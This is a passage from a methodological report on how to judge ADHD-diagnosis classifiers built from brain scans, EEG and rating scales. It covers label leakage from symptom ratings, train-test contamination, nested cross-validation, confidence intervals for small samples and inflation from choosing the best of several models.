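| Age first, then rating | 0.92 − 0.44 = 0.48 | 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.04 |
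| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.49 | 0.03 |

The two SHAP values add up to 0.52, which is exactly how far the boy's score is above the average. To rank inputs for the whole model, researchers average the size of each input's SHAP values over many people, ignoring their signs.

Permutation importance is a simpler method. The researcher shuffles one column of the data so that each person gets someone else's value, then measures how much the trained model's accuracy falls. If accuracy drops from 95% to 70%, the column has an importance of 25 points. The method can underrate columns that overlap. If the data include three symptom ratings, shuffling one may reduce accuracy only slightly because the other two still contain much of the same information.

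For the two-class network, SHAP ranked the Inattentive, Hyper/Impulsive and ADHD Index ratings highest, and high values of all three pushed the score towards ADHD. Other inputs, such as site, had much smaller effects. This is good evidence that the 99% result depends mainly on the ratings.

For the four-class network, Rehman and colleagues report permutation importance. The top columns are handedness, Full 2 IQ and several scan-quality measures, one of which they mistake for a measure of attention. This list is quite different from the SHAP list, and they do not explain why. Overlap between the ratings could account for some of the difference. So could the small test set, since shuffling a column for about 95 people gives an unstable result. The two lists also describe different networks. The high rank of Full 2 IQ is worrying because only controls had a score in Brown and colleagues' training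 data.

Rehman and colleagues say the explanations give psychologists insight into the diagnosis and help them trust it. But SHAP and permutation importance show only which inputs a model uses, not whether it should use them. If someone left the diagnosis column among the inputs by mistake, SHAP would correctly rank it as the most important input.

Inputs that come from the diagnostic process are hard to spot this way because they look sensible. A psychologist who reads that the network flagged a child because of high inattention ratings will probably agree, since inattention is part of how ADHD is defined. That agreement doesn't show whether the network could help with a child whose diagnosis is unknown. The list can still help find leakage if someone checks where each of the top few columns came from.

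### An earlier study with similar inputs

Rehman and colleagues compare their network with the models in *iPAL* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023). Their network scored 94.2%, higher than the 90.09% scored by the best iPAL model for four classes, a support vector machine. Both models had the same three ratings among their inputs, so we cannot tell from the comparison how well either would do without them. The two studies also used different people, 505 in one and 473 in the other.

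The paper does not compare the two-class results, where the combined dense and recurrent network's advantage disappears. Sharma and colleagues got 99.16% from a support vector machine on phenotypic data from 400 people, including the Inattentive and Hyper/Impulsive ratings. A neural network that used only brain scans scored 86.66%, and combining the two by vote gave 92.5%, so adding the scans made the result worse. With the study's 70–30 split, that is 1, 16 and 9 errors, respectively, among 120 people. The support vector machine, an older method, had already reached 99% on similar inputs before the combined network did.

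Sharma and colleagues removed medication status because most of its values were missing, and they report that including it had made no significant difference. Medication status could still reveal the diagnosis, but it adds little when a model already has symptom ratings, so a test that removes only one of these columns can miss the leakage in both.

In another iPAL result, the label itself may have been among the inputs. The result uses Nilearn's *ADHD dataset*, a 40-person sample that comes with a brain-imaging software library. After cleaning the data, Sharma and colleagues list 18 features for the support vector machine, mostly measures of head movement along with age, sex and site. The list also includes one column marking people with ADHD and another marking controls. Presumably one of them served as the label, which makes the other its exact opposite. The model scored 100%. Sharma and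 colleagues do not say whether they removed the second column, and I would not expect age, sex, site and head movement to produce a perfect score without that column.

### When a rating scale is a fair input

Ratings are legitimate inputs if a model's developers say that it scores questionnaires. Clinicians routinely use rating scales, parents can fill one in before the first appointment, and the ratings are the best evidence available. Shakeel, Antoniou and Adamou (2025) are fairly open about using them. Their model for adults uses scores from the CAARS, a rating scale for adult ADHD, and they use SHAP to show how other factors, such as depressive symptoms, change the weight of those scores.

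A model of this kind has to be compared with the scale's own cut-off, the score above which the questionnaire counts as positive. If the cut-off agrees with clinicians about 85 children in 100 and the network agrees about 86, the network improves agreement by one child in 100. At New York University, the network could not improve on the cut-off at all, because the recruitment rules guarantee that the cut-off is always right.

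The comparison also needs diagnoses from assessors who did not see the questionnaire. Even then, the questionnaire and the diagnosis will agree to some extent if the same parent fills in the questionnaire and answers the diagnostic interview, because both record that parent's view of the child. A stricter test would use ratings from a teacher whom the assessors did not consult.

Rehman and colleagues claim more than this defence supports when they write that their network can "detect patterns that human observers might miss". Its most important inputs are scores for symptoms that human observers had already noticed and recorded.

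### Refitting without the ratings

An ablation test, in which researchers remove some inputs and measure the change in performance, would settle how much the network depends on the ratings. It requires four results on the same people and the same splits:

| Inputs | Model | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| All the original columns | The network | The published claim |
| All except the forbidden columns | The network, trained again from the start | What it can do without the diagnostic process |
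| The three ratings only | The scale's cut-off or a logistic classifier | What the questionnaire can do without a network |
| Age, sex, handedness and IQ only | A logistic classifier | What a few simple facts can do |

All the columns that reveal the diagnosis have to be removed together, because the network can use any that remain in place of the missing ones. The network also has to be retrained without them. If it was trained with the ratings, it may have made little use of the other columns, so blanking out the ratings in the finished model would understate how well the other columns can predict the diagnosis.

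The developers should then report the drop between the first two results, in both accuracy and balanced accuracy. Calling everyone in the 473 records a control would be right 61.5% of the time. If the retrained network scored about 70%, it would classify roughly 83 of the 118 test participants correctly instead of 117, and the ratings would account for nearly all of its advantage. If it still scored above 90%, the developers should also remove the doubtful columns, starting with Full 2 IQ and site, before concluding that the network had found something new.

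Rehman and colleagues do not report this test, and no such result is known for their network. Brown and colleagues' work on the same dataset, without ratings or medication status, is the closest evidence and suggests an accuracy of about 70 to 75%. More flexible models did not help in that work. With nine personal characteristics as inputs, a linear support vector machine scored 75.0% in cross-validation, while two versions that could represent more complicated combinations scored 74.2% and 73.8%. A deep network might do better, and Rehman and colleagues could check in an afternoon because the table has only 473 rows.

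## Checking that training and test data are separate

A classifier with legitimate inputs can still get an inflated score if information about the test participants reaches it during development. This is rarely deliberate. It usually happens in a harmless-looking preparation step, or when researchers cut each child's recording into many pieces and pieces from the same child end up in both the training and test data. The checks below follow the order in which a developer normally works.

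*Common pitfalls*, a guide from the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, advises splitting the data before any preprocessing and never fitting anything on the test set. Fitting includes calculating an average or range and selecting the best features, as well as training the network, because the results all depend on the people whose data were used.

### Filling gaps and rescaling

Suppose a developer replaces missing IQ scores with the average of all 100 participants. If the 80 training participants average 108 and the 20 test participants average 104, each missing score is filled in as 107.2, instead of the 108 that the training data alone would give. The test data have affected the inputs, but hardly enough to matter.

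Filling in missing scores by diagnosis is much worse. If the developer replaces each missing IQ score with the average for that person's diagnostic group (106 for ADHD and 114 for controls in the ADHD-200 training data), every test participant with a missing score gets one of two values, and the network can infer the diagnosis from that value. A methods section that mentions replacing missing values with the "class mean" should worry a reader.

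Statisticians have disagreed about whether data-preparation steps that ignore the diagnosis can safely use the whole sample. The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* allows researchers to screen features on the whole sample if the screening doesn't use the diagnosis, for example by keeping the 1,000 features that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes that this is safe. Developers can avoid the dispute by calculating every average and range from the training participants and applying the same numbers to the test participants.

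The usual sign of trouble is a preprocessing section that describes scaling without specifying which data determined the range. Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming 3D MRI to 2D Feature Maps Using Pre-Trained Models*, report 86% accuracy for an LSTM that used ADHD-200 scans and personal characteristics. They rescaled the characteristics to run from 0 to 1 as the last step of preprocessing, but their description does not mention the split between training and test data. Scaling alone is unlikely to explain the 86% accuracy. A bigger worry is that their inputs include a column for learning disorders and oppositional defiant disorder, taken from the secondary diagnosis.

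### Choosing features with everyone's data

Brain-scan datasets have far more features than participants, so developers often keep only the features that differ most between the ADHD and control groups. If they select those features using data from every participant and then cross-validate, the test participants have already influenced the selection. Researchers call this circular feature selection, and it can produce an excellent score even when the features are random numbers.

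If a computer gave each of 60 people 5,000 random numbers as features, then randomly labeled 30 of the people ADHD and 30 control, no classifier could do better than 50% on new people. But with 30 people per group, the two groups' averages for a typical feature would differ by about 0.2 standard deviations by chance, and the ten largest differences would average about 0.87.

Suppose a researcher keeps those ten features and runs ten-fold cross-validation. Each test person's data helped create the differences between the groups, so their values tend to fall on the side that matches their label. Ten independent features that each differ by 0.87 put the groups *d* = 0.87 × √10 = 2.75 apart. The best possible accuracy is Φ(*d*/2), so the classifier will score about 92%. If the researcher instead chose ten features in each fold using only the 54 training people, the score would be about 50%.

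Pulini and colleagues report inflation of up to 40% in simulations, close to the 42 points in this example. The inflation shrinks as the sample grows, because chance differences are smaller in larger groups. With 600 people, the same mistake would give an accuracy of about 67%.

The same problem occurs with real measurements. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook chapter, describes analyses of datasets with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 features. When features were selected outside the cross-validation, the error rate was close to zero, but it was 15 to 20% higher on samples held out from the start. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) could get an error rate of zero even after scrambling the labels.

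In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) measured how leakage affects models that use functional connectivity from brain scans to predict age, reasoning test scores and ratings of attention problems. They judged each model by the correlation *r* between its predictions and the true values. In one dataset of about 400 to 600 young people, an analysis without leakage could not predict attention problems (*r* = 0.01), but selecting features using all participants, including those in the test set, raised *r* to 0.48. The same mistake raised *r* from 0.30 to 0.47 for reasoning and only from 0.80 to 0.83 for age. Leakage therefore inflated performance most where the scans contained the least real information about what was being predicted, which is a bad sign for ADHD research.

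Using test participants' data to choose brain regions for a classifier is easy to spot when a paper reports *t*-tests on the full sample and then trains on the regions that differed. It's harder to spot when the list of regions comes from an earlier paper. Pulini and colleagues reasonably treat features chosen from prior studies as independent, but many earlier ADHD papers used the ADHD-200 participants. A new model tested on those participants may therefore use regions that were chosen partly from their data. Researchers can avoid this by repeating the selection inside every training fold or by taking the list from a study of different people.

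### Copying people to balance the groups

Most samples contain fewer people with ADHD than controls. Some developers even out the groups by oversampling, or adding copies of records from the smaller group. A popular variant called SMOTE adds synthetic records whose values lie between those of two similar real people. If the developer does either before splitting the data, a person's record can end up in the training set while a copy of it, or a synthetic record based on it, ends up in the test set.

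If a dataset has 60 controls and 30 people with ADHD, copying each person with ADHD once gives 120 rows. A random 80–20 split puts 24 rows in the test set, about 12 of them from people with ADHD. Each of those 12 has an 81% chance (96 in 119) that its other copy is in the training set. If the network memorises its training rows but correctly labels only 60% of the people it hasn't seen in each group, it will get about 92% of the ADHD test rows and 60% of the controls right. Its accuracy will then appear to be about 76% instead of 60%.

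Rosenblatt and colleagues simulated a similar error by duplicating 20% of their participants before the split. The correlation between predicted and actual attention-problem scores, again near zero without the error, rose by 0.28.

Readers can check whether the dataset has more rows than participants, or whether the test set has equal groups when the original sample was unequal. Developers should split the data first and oversample only the training set, so that the test set contains only real people in their original proportions.

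### Cutting one person into many examples

Developers can turn a few minutes of EEG from one child into dozens of examples by cutting the recording into short segments. They do the same with MRI when they treat each slice, repeated scan or time window as a separate example. If they then split the examples at random, most children will have data in both the training and test sets.

The public EEG dataset of 121 children yields about 34 four-second segments per child. If ten-fold cross-validation splits these segments at random, about 31 of each child's segments go into the training set and three or four into the test set. Segments from the same child resemble each other for reasons unrelated to ADHD, such as how well the skull conducts electricity. A network can therefore label a test segment by matching it to a child whose diagnosis it learned in training, which won't work for a new patient.

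A subject-wise split solves this problem by putting all of one person's data in either the training set or the test set. Two studies published in autumn 2026 compared the two kinds of split on these 121 children. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, 2026) tested six models on four-second segments. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) tested a random forest on two-second segments that overlapped by half. *Integrating socioeconomic context with multimodal EEG data for improved ADHD risk screening* (Sadi, Hossain and Tawhid, 2026) also reports results from both kinds of split for the same children.

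| Study | Model | Random segments | Unseen children | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geethapriya and Pattabiraman | Support vector machine | 90.0% | 65.6% | 24.4 |
| | Random forest | 86.3% | 65.1% | 21.2 |
| | Logistic classifier | 73.8% | 59.9% | 13.9 |
| | Convolutional and LSTM | 72.5% | 65.7% | 6.9 |
| | LSTM | 65.3% | 61.6% | 3.7 |
| | Convolutional | 75.2% | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Aggul (balanced accuracy) | Random forest | 95.6% | 61.0% | 34.6 |
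| Sadi and colleagues | Convolutional and GRU | 97.5–97.9% | 80.4% | about 17 |

Aggul repeated the comparison on 149 adults, 100 of them with Parkinson's disease, and balanced accuracy fell from 92.0% to 56.2%. So the problem isn't limited to ADHD or to this one set of recordings.

Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude that convolutional networks generalise to new children while models using hand-made features do not, but the evidence is weak. Their convolutional network lost little accuracy on unseen children partly because it had gained little from being tested on familiar ones, reaching only 75.2% on random segments. The network Sadi and colleagues used also has convolutional layers, and it lost about 17 points. On unseen children, Geethapriya and Pattabiraman's convolutional network had the same AUC as their support vector machine, 0.72, and correctly classified only 53% of the control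 segments.

*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger counterexample. Its convolutional network identified Alzheimer's disease with 99.8% accuracy on random EEG segments but 53.0% on unseen people, which is indistinguishable from guessing. For a network that detected seizures, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1%. This fall was probably smaller because each patient had segments both with and without seizures, so recognising the patient didn't reveal whether a segment contained a seizure.

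Testing on random segments can rank model designs in the wrong order. In Geethapriya and Pattabiraman's results, the support vector machine beats the convolutional network by 15 points on random segments but loses by seven on unseen children. Sadi and colleagues defend random segments as a standard way to compare designs when there are too few people for a subject-wise split, though they acknowledge that the results don't show how a model would do on new people.

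This mistake probably accounts for many of the near-perfect EEG results. Sadi and colleagues class ten earlier results on the same 121 children as segment-level, with accuracies between 93.7% and 100%. Brookshire and colleagues checked 12 ADHD papers and counted seven as splitting by segment, four as splitting by subject and one as unclear. They counted a paper as splitting by segment if it described segments but did not mention keeping each subject's data together, so a few of the seven may have split by subject.

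Several clues can reveal a segment-wise split:

- The paper says that the researchers shuffled "samples", "epochs" or "images" before dividing them.
- The test set contains hundreds or thousands of examples, although the study had only about a hundred people.
- The results hardly vary between test sets. The standard deviation of Aggul's balanced accuracy was 0.4 points with random segments and 15.1 points with unseen children.

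A scan can be split into slices as long as all of a person's slices go into the same set, either training or test. Hosseini and colleagues extracted features from 200 slices per person but joined each person's features into a single map, so no one's slices could end up in both sets.

### Brothers and sisters

Siblings share genes and a home, so a network trained on one twin may classify the other more accurately than it would an unrelated person. Keeping each family entirely in either the training set or the test set avoids this problem. Large studies such as ABCD include many siblings, and a paper that uses their data should mention family identifiers when it describes the split.

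This leak had little effect in Rosenblatt and colleagues' tests. Ignoring families when splitting the data raised *r* by at most 0.02 in the full datasets. Even when they used only twins from ABCD (563 pairs), *r* rose by just 0.02 for attention problems and reasoning and 0.04 for age. Two other mistakes also did little to raise *r*. Correcting for site using the training and test data together changed it by at most 0.01, and removing the influence of personal characteristics in the same way generally lowered it.

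These results are reassuring for large samples and simple models, but they don't show that a small study can ignore families. In repeated samples of 100 ABCD participants, family leakage changed *r* for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. Rosenblatt and colleagues used linear methods, and warn that neural networks may be more susceptible to leakage because they can memorise data.

### Choosing the stopping point or the best model

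A network's accuracy on new people changes during training, so developers have to decide when to stop. They also choose the number of layers, the learning rate and many other settings. Making these choices by looking at test accuracy inflates the reported score.

Amini, Alijanpour and colleagues (2025), in *ADHDeepNet From Raw EEG to Diagnosis*, show how this can happen after a careful start. They split the same 121 children subject-wise and tuned the network using only the training children. It labelled 112 children correctly, or 92.6%. They then tried 18 ways of adding random noise to the training data and scored each one on the test children. Accuracy ranged from 93.4% to 99.17% (120 of the 121 children), and the abstract reports the highest figure. Adding noise may well have helped, since even the worst setting did slightly better than none. But nobody can tell how much of the roughly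 six-point gap between the worst and best settings came from choosing the best one on the test children. Choosing the noise setting on the training children, like the other settings, would have avoided the problem.

The 92.6% is itself surprisingly high. Amini and colleagues also tested EEGNet, a small published network, and got 86.8% on unseen children. Aggul got 71.9% with EEGNet on the same 121 children. The two studies differed in segment length, filtering and tuning, but it isn't clear whether those differences explain the 15-point gap.

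The stopping point is harder to check because papers often use "validation set" both for the data used to decide when to stop training and for the data used to calculate the results. Sadi and colleagues stopped training according to performance on a validation set, and say they calculated their results from "the validation set of each fold". They don't make clear whether these were the same children. If they were, the 80.4% is somewhat too high, but it isn't affected if other children were set aside to decide when to stop.

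### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation prevents most of these mistakes by putting one cross-validation inside another. The inner one chooses the settings, and the outer one tests the result on people whose data were not used to choose them. *Benchmarking EEG feature families for ADHD research in children and adolescents* (Sanchis, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to follow. The study used five outer and four inner groups of participants, and used only the training data to decide how to fill in missing values, scale and select features, and tune the models.

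In the pseudocode below, "settings" include the number of features, the number of training passes and the threshold. Any correction for site or confounds also belongs inside FIT.

```
FIT(people, settings):
    calculate fill-in values from these people and apply them
    calculate the scaling from these people and apply it
    choose features using these people and their diagnoses
    if the settings include oversampling, add the copies now
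    train the network for the number of passes in the settings
    return the fill-in values, scaling, feature list and network

PREDICT(model, new people):
    apply the stored fill-in values, scaling and feature list
    run the network on each person's segments or scans
    average the outputs to get one score per person

divide everyone into 5 outer groups, keeping families together
for each outer group TEST:
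    REST = everyone outside TEST
    divide REST into 4 inner groups, keeping families together
    for each candidate set of settings:
        for each inner group CHECK:
            model = FIT(REST without CHECK, settings)
            compare PREDICT(model, CHECK) with the diagnoses
    BEST = the settings with the best average result
    model = FIT(REST, BEST)
    save PREDICT(model, TEST)

compare the saved predictions with the diagnoses
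```

With 20 candidate settings, this procedure trains the network 5 × (20 × 4 + 1) = 405 times, which is practical on a small dataset. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman's convolutional network took about 54 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so all 405 runs would take about six hours.

The result of nested cross-validation estimates how well the whole procedure works, rather than any single model, because each outer group may end up with different settings. To get one model for use, the developer runs the inner part once more on all participants' data.

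Nested cross-validation doesn't prevent an inflated result when a developer runs the whole procedure for many kinds of model and reports the highest score. Sanchis and colleagues compared 216 combinations of features, segment lengths and classifiers on each task. The best AUC was 0.773, from 123 participants, and they state that its interval of 0.69 to 0.85 does not account for picking the highest score.

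### What to ask the authors

Papers often leave out the details that these checks need. Pulini and colleagues had to write to the authors of 17 studies to ask how they had selected features, and could settle only nine of the cases. Even careful readers can disagree. Brookshire and colleagues classed an EEG paper by TaghiBeyglou and colleagues as split by subject, while Sadi and colleagues list what appears to be the same paper among the segment-level results. Some questions are worth sending:

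- How many different people are in each test set, and does anyone have a scan, slice or segment in both training and test? A list of participant numbers for each fold would settle this.
- Whose data did you use to fill gaps, set the scaling and choose the features? If the features came from an earlier paper, did it use the same participants?
- Did you oversample before or after the split, and how many real people with ADHD were in the test set?
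- Were there siblings in the sample, and did you keep them together?
- Which people's results decided when training stopped?
- How many versions of the model did you score on the test set before choosing the one in the paper?
- What accuracy do you get if you shuffle the diagnoses between people and rerun everything from the first preparation step? Each person's segments must all get the same shuffled diagnosis. Balanced accuracy should average about 50% over many shuffles, and a much higher figure means that the procedure leaks.

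## Checking that there are enough people to train and test a network

Even with a clean split, a score depends partly on which people are in the test set. The number of people in the test set determines how precisely a study can measure accuracy, and the number in the training set limits what the network can learn. This section covers testing first because a small test set can make any network look good by chance.

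### How far luck can move a score

Suppose a network labels 18 of 20 test participants correctly. It scores 90%, but a worse network could also get 18 right by luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with a result. The exact binomial interval finds each end separately, for *k* correct labels out of *n*:

- The lower end is the true accuracy at which *k* or more correct labels would occur 2.5% of the time.
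- The upper end is the true accuracy at which *k* or fewer correct labels would occur 2.5% of the time.

For 18 out of 20, the lower end is the value of *p* that solves

190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025

The terms on the left are the chances of exactly 18, 19 and 20 correct labels. Solving the equation gives a lower limit of 0.683, and the matching calculation gives an upper limit of 0.988. Any statistics package can calculate both limits.

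| Correct labels | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82–95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |
| 117 of 118 | 99% | 95–100% |

The last row is the two-class result of Rehman and colleagues. Even the lower end of its interval is far above the 61.5% that comes from calling everyone a control. Chance therefore doesn't explain the score, which again suggests that the symptom ratings among the inputs do. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so if a model has leakage, testing it on more people narrows the interval without correcting the score.

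The calculation also assumes that each result comes from a different person. A thousand EEG segments from 20 children should count as 20 results.

Sensitivity and specificity have wider intervals than accuracy because each uses only part of the test set. *DeepFMRI* (Riaz, Asad and colleagues, 2020) reports 73.1% accuracy for a network tested on 41 people from New York University, 29 of them with ADHD. The reported percentages imply that the network labelled 30 people correctly, which gives an interval of 57 to 86% for accuracy. It correctly labelled 19 of the 29 people with ADHD (an interval of 46 to 82% for sensitivity) and 11 of the 12 controls (62 to nearly 100% for specificity). A program that labelled everyone as having ADHD would have been right about 29 people, one fewer than the network.

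The number of people needed in a test set is approximately *n* = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / w², where *p* is the expected accuracy and *w* is the acceptable error in either direction. Measuring an accuracy of 70% to within five percentage points takes about 320 people, and measuring 90% takes about 140. Measuring sensitivity takes the same number of people with ADHD, plus the controls. *Sample Size Analysis for Machine Learning Clinical Validation Studies* likewise describes the aim of validation as measuring performance precisely, rather than the usual aim of passing a yes-or-no significance test.

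### Drawing small studies from a large one

Depression research shows most clearly how small samples affect measured accuracy. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) used structural MRI scans of 1,868 people, half of them with major depression. A linear support vector machine trained and tested on the full sample reached 61% accuracy.

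They then imitated small studies by drawing 1,000 random samples of each size from the same dataset. They evaluated the classifier in each sample with leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one person at a time and trains on all the others. With 20 people, accuracy ranged from 10 to 95%, and a team that happened to recruit the 95% sample would have had no sign that the figure was misleading. With 100 people, the range was 35 to 81%.

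Small studies often recruit unusually similar patients, which may be one reason larger ADHD studies report lower accuracy. That can't explain these results, because the samples were random. The same pattern also appeared with a dummy classifier that ignored the scans.

Flint and colleagues also varied the training and test sets separately:

| What they varied | Accuracy with 20 people | Accuracy with 100 people |
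|---|---|---|
| Training set, always testing on 300 people | 32–69% | 51–70% |
| Test set, always using the same classifier | 35–95% | 51–79% |

When tested on 300 participants, none of the classifiers trained on these small samples scored above 70%. Training on a small sample sometimes produced a bad classifier, but mediocre classifiers looked excellent only when the test set was small. A large test set fixes this problem, and other researchers can supply one if the developers share their model.

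A test set of 100 was still rather small. The classifier scored 70% or more on 13% of the test sets of that size. That should happen less than 5% of the time if its true accuracy is 61%, so the 300 people these test sets were drawn from were probably a little easier to classify than average.

### Why cross-validated scores are less certain than they look

The binomial interval is a best case for cross-validation, because each fold trains a slightly different model and the folds share most of their training data. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) combines brain-imaging results with simulations to estimate how far a cross-validated score typically lies from the true accuracy. The ranges below should contain 90% of scores. The binomial column assumes a true accuracy of 75%, and its last entry was calculated for this report.

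| People | Binomial range | Varoquaux's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60–87% | ±15 points |
| 100 | 68–82% | ±10 points |
| 300 | 71–79% | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 73–77% | ±3 points |

Many papers report the spread of scores across cross-validation folds, which makes the result look too certain. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars calculated from that spread were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

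Ain, Temizel and Jawed (2026) tested *D-GATNet*, a network that uses changes in functional connectivity during a scan, by ten-fold cross-validation on 194 people from Peking University. Balanced accuracy was 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points across folds of about 19 people. The margin of error depends on how it is calculated. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 and multiplying by 1.96 gives about 3.5 points either way, the binomial formula for 194 people gives about five, and Varoquaux's estimates suggest between six and ten. The best earlier result in their comparison was 79.5%, so luck could account for much of *D-GATNet*'s lead.

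A larger sample reduces the effect of chance on a classifier's score, but it does not remove the bias from leakage, which occurs when test data influence training. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, trained classifiers on random numbers, for which the true accuracy is 50%. When they used everyone's data to choose features and settings before cross-validation, the scores were too high even with 1,000 people. With nested cross-validation or a separate test set, scores averaged about 50% at every sample size from 20 upwards. A small study can therefore give an unbiased estimate of accuracy, although the estimate will be imprecise.

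Vabalas and colleagues also reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, with a median sample of 80 people. As in ADHD research, reported accuracy tended to be higher in smaller studies, and sample size alone accounted for 49% of the variation.

### Choosing the best of several models

Reporting only the best of several models' scores tends to overstate accuracy. If eight models each have a true accuracy of 95% and are tested on 118 participants, the standard error of each score, its typical distance from the true accuracy, is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 118) = 0.020, or two percentage points. The best of eight independent scores is on average 1.42 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the expected top score is about 98%.

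This example closely matches the two-class comparison by Rehman and colleagues, whose eight models averaged exactly 95%. If each model's true accuracy were 95% and their errors were independent, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one model made no more than one error. That chance would be lower if the models tended to make the same errors. Two of the eight scored only 90%, which would be surprising if all were equally good, so some of the differences are probably real.

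The ranking of the top models is much less certain. The decision tree made about five errors and the winning network made one. If the network corrected four of the tree's errors and made no new ones, the two models disagreed on only four people. Were the models equally good, each would be equally likely to be right about each of those people, and one or the other would be right about all four by chance one time in eight.

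The effect is larger when the true accuracy is lower, because scores then vary more. The table gives the expected top score for models that all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors.

| Models tried | 40 test participants | 118 test participants | 1,000 test participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| 20 | 84% | 78% | 73% |
| 50 | 86% | 79% | 73% |

A few ordinary choices can produce dozens of versions of a classifier. Varoquaux got almost 50 by combining two kinds of classifier with common options for smoothing and feature selection. Each version had to tell from one person's fMRI scans whether that person was looking at faces or places. Varoquaux had swapped the labels in every other session, so the true accuracy was 50%. The versions scored between 44% and 52% with all 12 sessions, but the best one reached 71% with only four.

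Reporting only the best of several results doesn't explain every high score. Hosseini and colleagues tried four network designs with two sets of inputs and reported 86.4% accuracy for the best combination. They had at most 558 people after balancing the groups, so picking the best of the eight combinations would add only about two percentage points.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures how often the whole procedure would score this well if there were nothing to learn. The researcher shuffles the diagnoses between people, leaves everything else unchanged, and repeats every step that uses the diagnoses. After many shuffles, the *p*-value is

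p = (1 + shuffles that scored at least as high as the real data) / (1 + total shuffles)

If 30 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, *p* is 31/1,000, or 0.031. A developer who chose the best of eight models should train all eight after each shuffle and keep the top score, so that the comparison accounts for choosing the best model. Varoquaux estimated from a literature search that only about 15% of fMRI decoding studies used permutation tests.

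Computing time limits how many shuffles are practical. The nested cross-validation described earlier takes about six hours for a small convolutional network, so 999 shuffles would take eight months on one processor. Ninety-nine shuffles would take about 25 days and could still give a *p*-value as low as 0.01. Trying fewer settings or using several processors would shorten these times.

The test is easy to pass. With 1,000 people in equal groups, an accuracy of 54% would usually pass, although it would be useless in a clinic. A model that relies on symptom ratings would also pass easily, because the ratings are related to the diagnosis.

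### More inputs than people

How well a network performs depends partly on the number of people it is trained on, relative to the number of inputs. A large test set will show if the network performs poorly, but it won't improve the network.

RSNA's *Artificial Intelligence Boosts MRI Detection of ADHD* (2019), a press release from a radiologists' society, describes a network trained on the ADHD-200 dataset, which had 973 participants. Three of the network's four input channels took 4,005, 17,955 and 61,425 functional connectivity values, each set calculated with a different brain atlas. The fourth took seven personal characteristics, including age, sex, handedness and IQ. The network therefore received 83,385 connectivity values per person, about 86 times the number of participants in the dataset.

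With so many inputs, a classifier can fit any set of diagnoses. For example, if three points on a sheet of paper don't all lie on one line, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two. Each point's two coordinates are its inputs. In the same way, a weighted sum of 83,385 inputs can perfectly separate 973 people into two diagnostic groups, even if the diagnoses are random.

A classifier overfits when it learns details of the training participants that do not recur in new people, as several of Brown and colleagues' scan-based models did.

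The multichannel network's additional inputs improved its performance modestly. In cross-validation, the AUC was 0.77 with personal characteristics alone, 0.67 to 0.69 with each set of connectivity values alone, and 0.82 with all the inputs combined. In the study's held-out test, the combined network's AUC was 0.74.

The number of people needed for training depends on how much the groups differ and how many irrelevant measurements the classifier is given. In one simulation, Vabalas and colleagues used 50 features, ten of which differed between the groups by 0.5 standard deviations. By the formula given earlier, the best possible accuracy is Φ(0.5 × √10 / 2), or 79%. A support vector machine needed about 700 people to reach 77%. The ENIGMA differences in brain anatomy between children with and without ADHD are less than half as large as the differences in this simulation, so a classifier picking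 them out from many irrelevant measurements would need more people.

Flint and colleagues found no improvement in average accuracy beyond about 30 training participants, although each scan supplied 58,255 values. They suggest that their linear classifier was learning a rule simple enough to learn from a few people. If so, more people would help only a model that could learn more complicated rules.

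A learning curve can show whether training on more people would improve a model. The developer trains the same model on, for example, 50, 100, 200 and 400 people and tests each version on the same large test set. If accuracy is still rising at 400, more people would probably help. If it has levelled off, the developer needs better inputs or a different model.

### Making the most of a small training set

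Regularisation discourages a network from fitting details too closely. One common method adds a penalty to the loss that training tries to reduce:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, so no single input can easily dominate. Another method, dropout, switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Rehman and colleagues' network used a dropout rate of 50%.

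Training also starts from random weights, and with a small dataset, different starting weights can produce quite different networks. Ain and colleagues trained five versions of their network from different starting weights and combined their predictions by voting. Without the voting, balanced accuracy fell from 85.2% to 77.1%. If a paper reports only one training run, much of its score may therefore come from lucky starting weights.

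Augmentation adds altered copies of training data, such as slightly rotated images or shorter stretches of a scan. This can teach a network to ignore changes unrelated to the diagnosis, but ten versions of one child's scan contain no information about other children. Some alterations also make the data unrealistic. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Psychiatric Disorder Detection via Self-supervised Learning on Frequency-enhanced Brain Networks*, object to randomly deleting connections from a brain network because the result may no longer resemble a real brain. Their method instead describes each scan twice, by how brain activity changes over time and by the frequencies in that activity.

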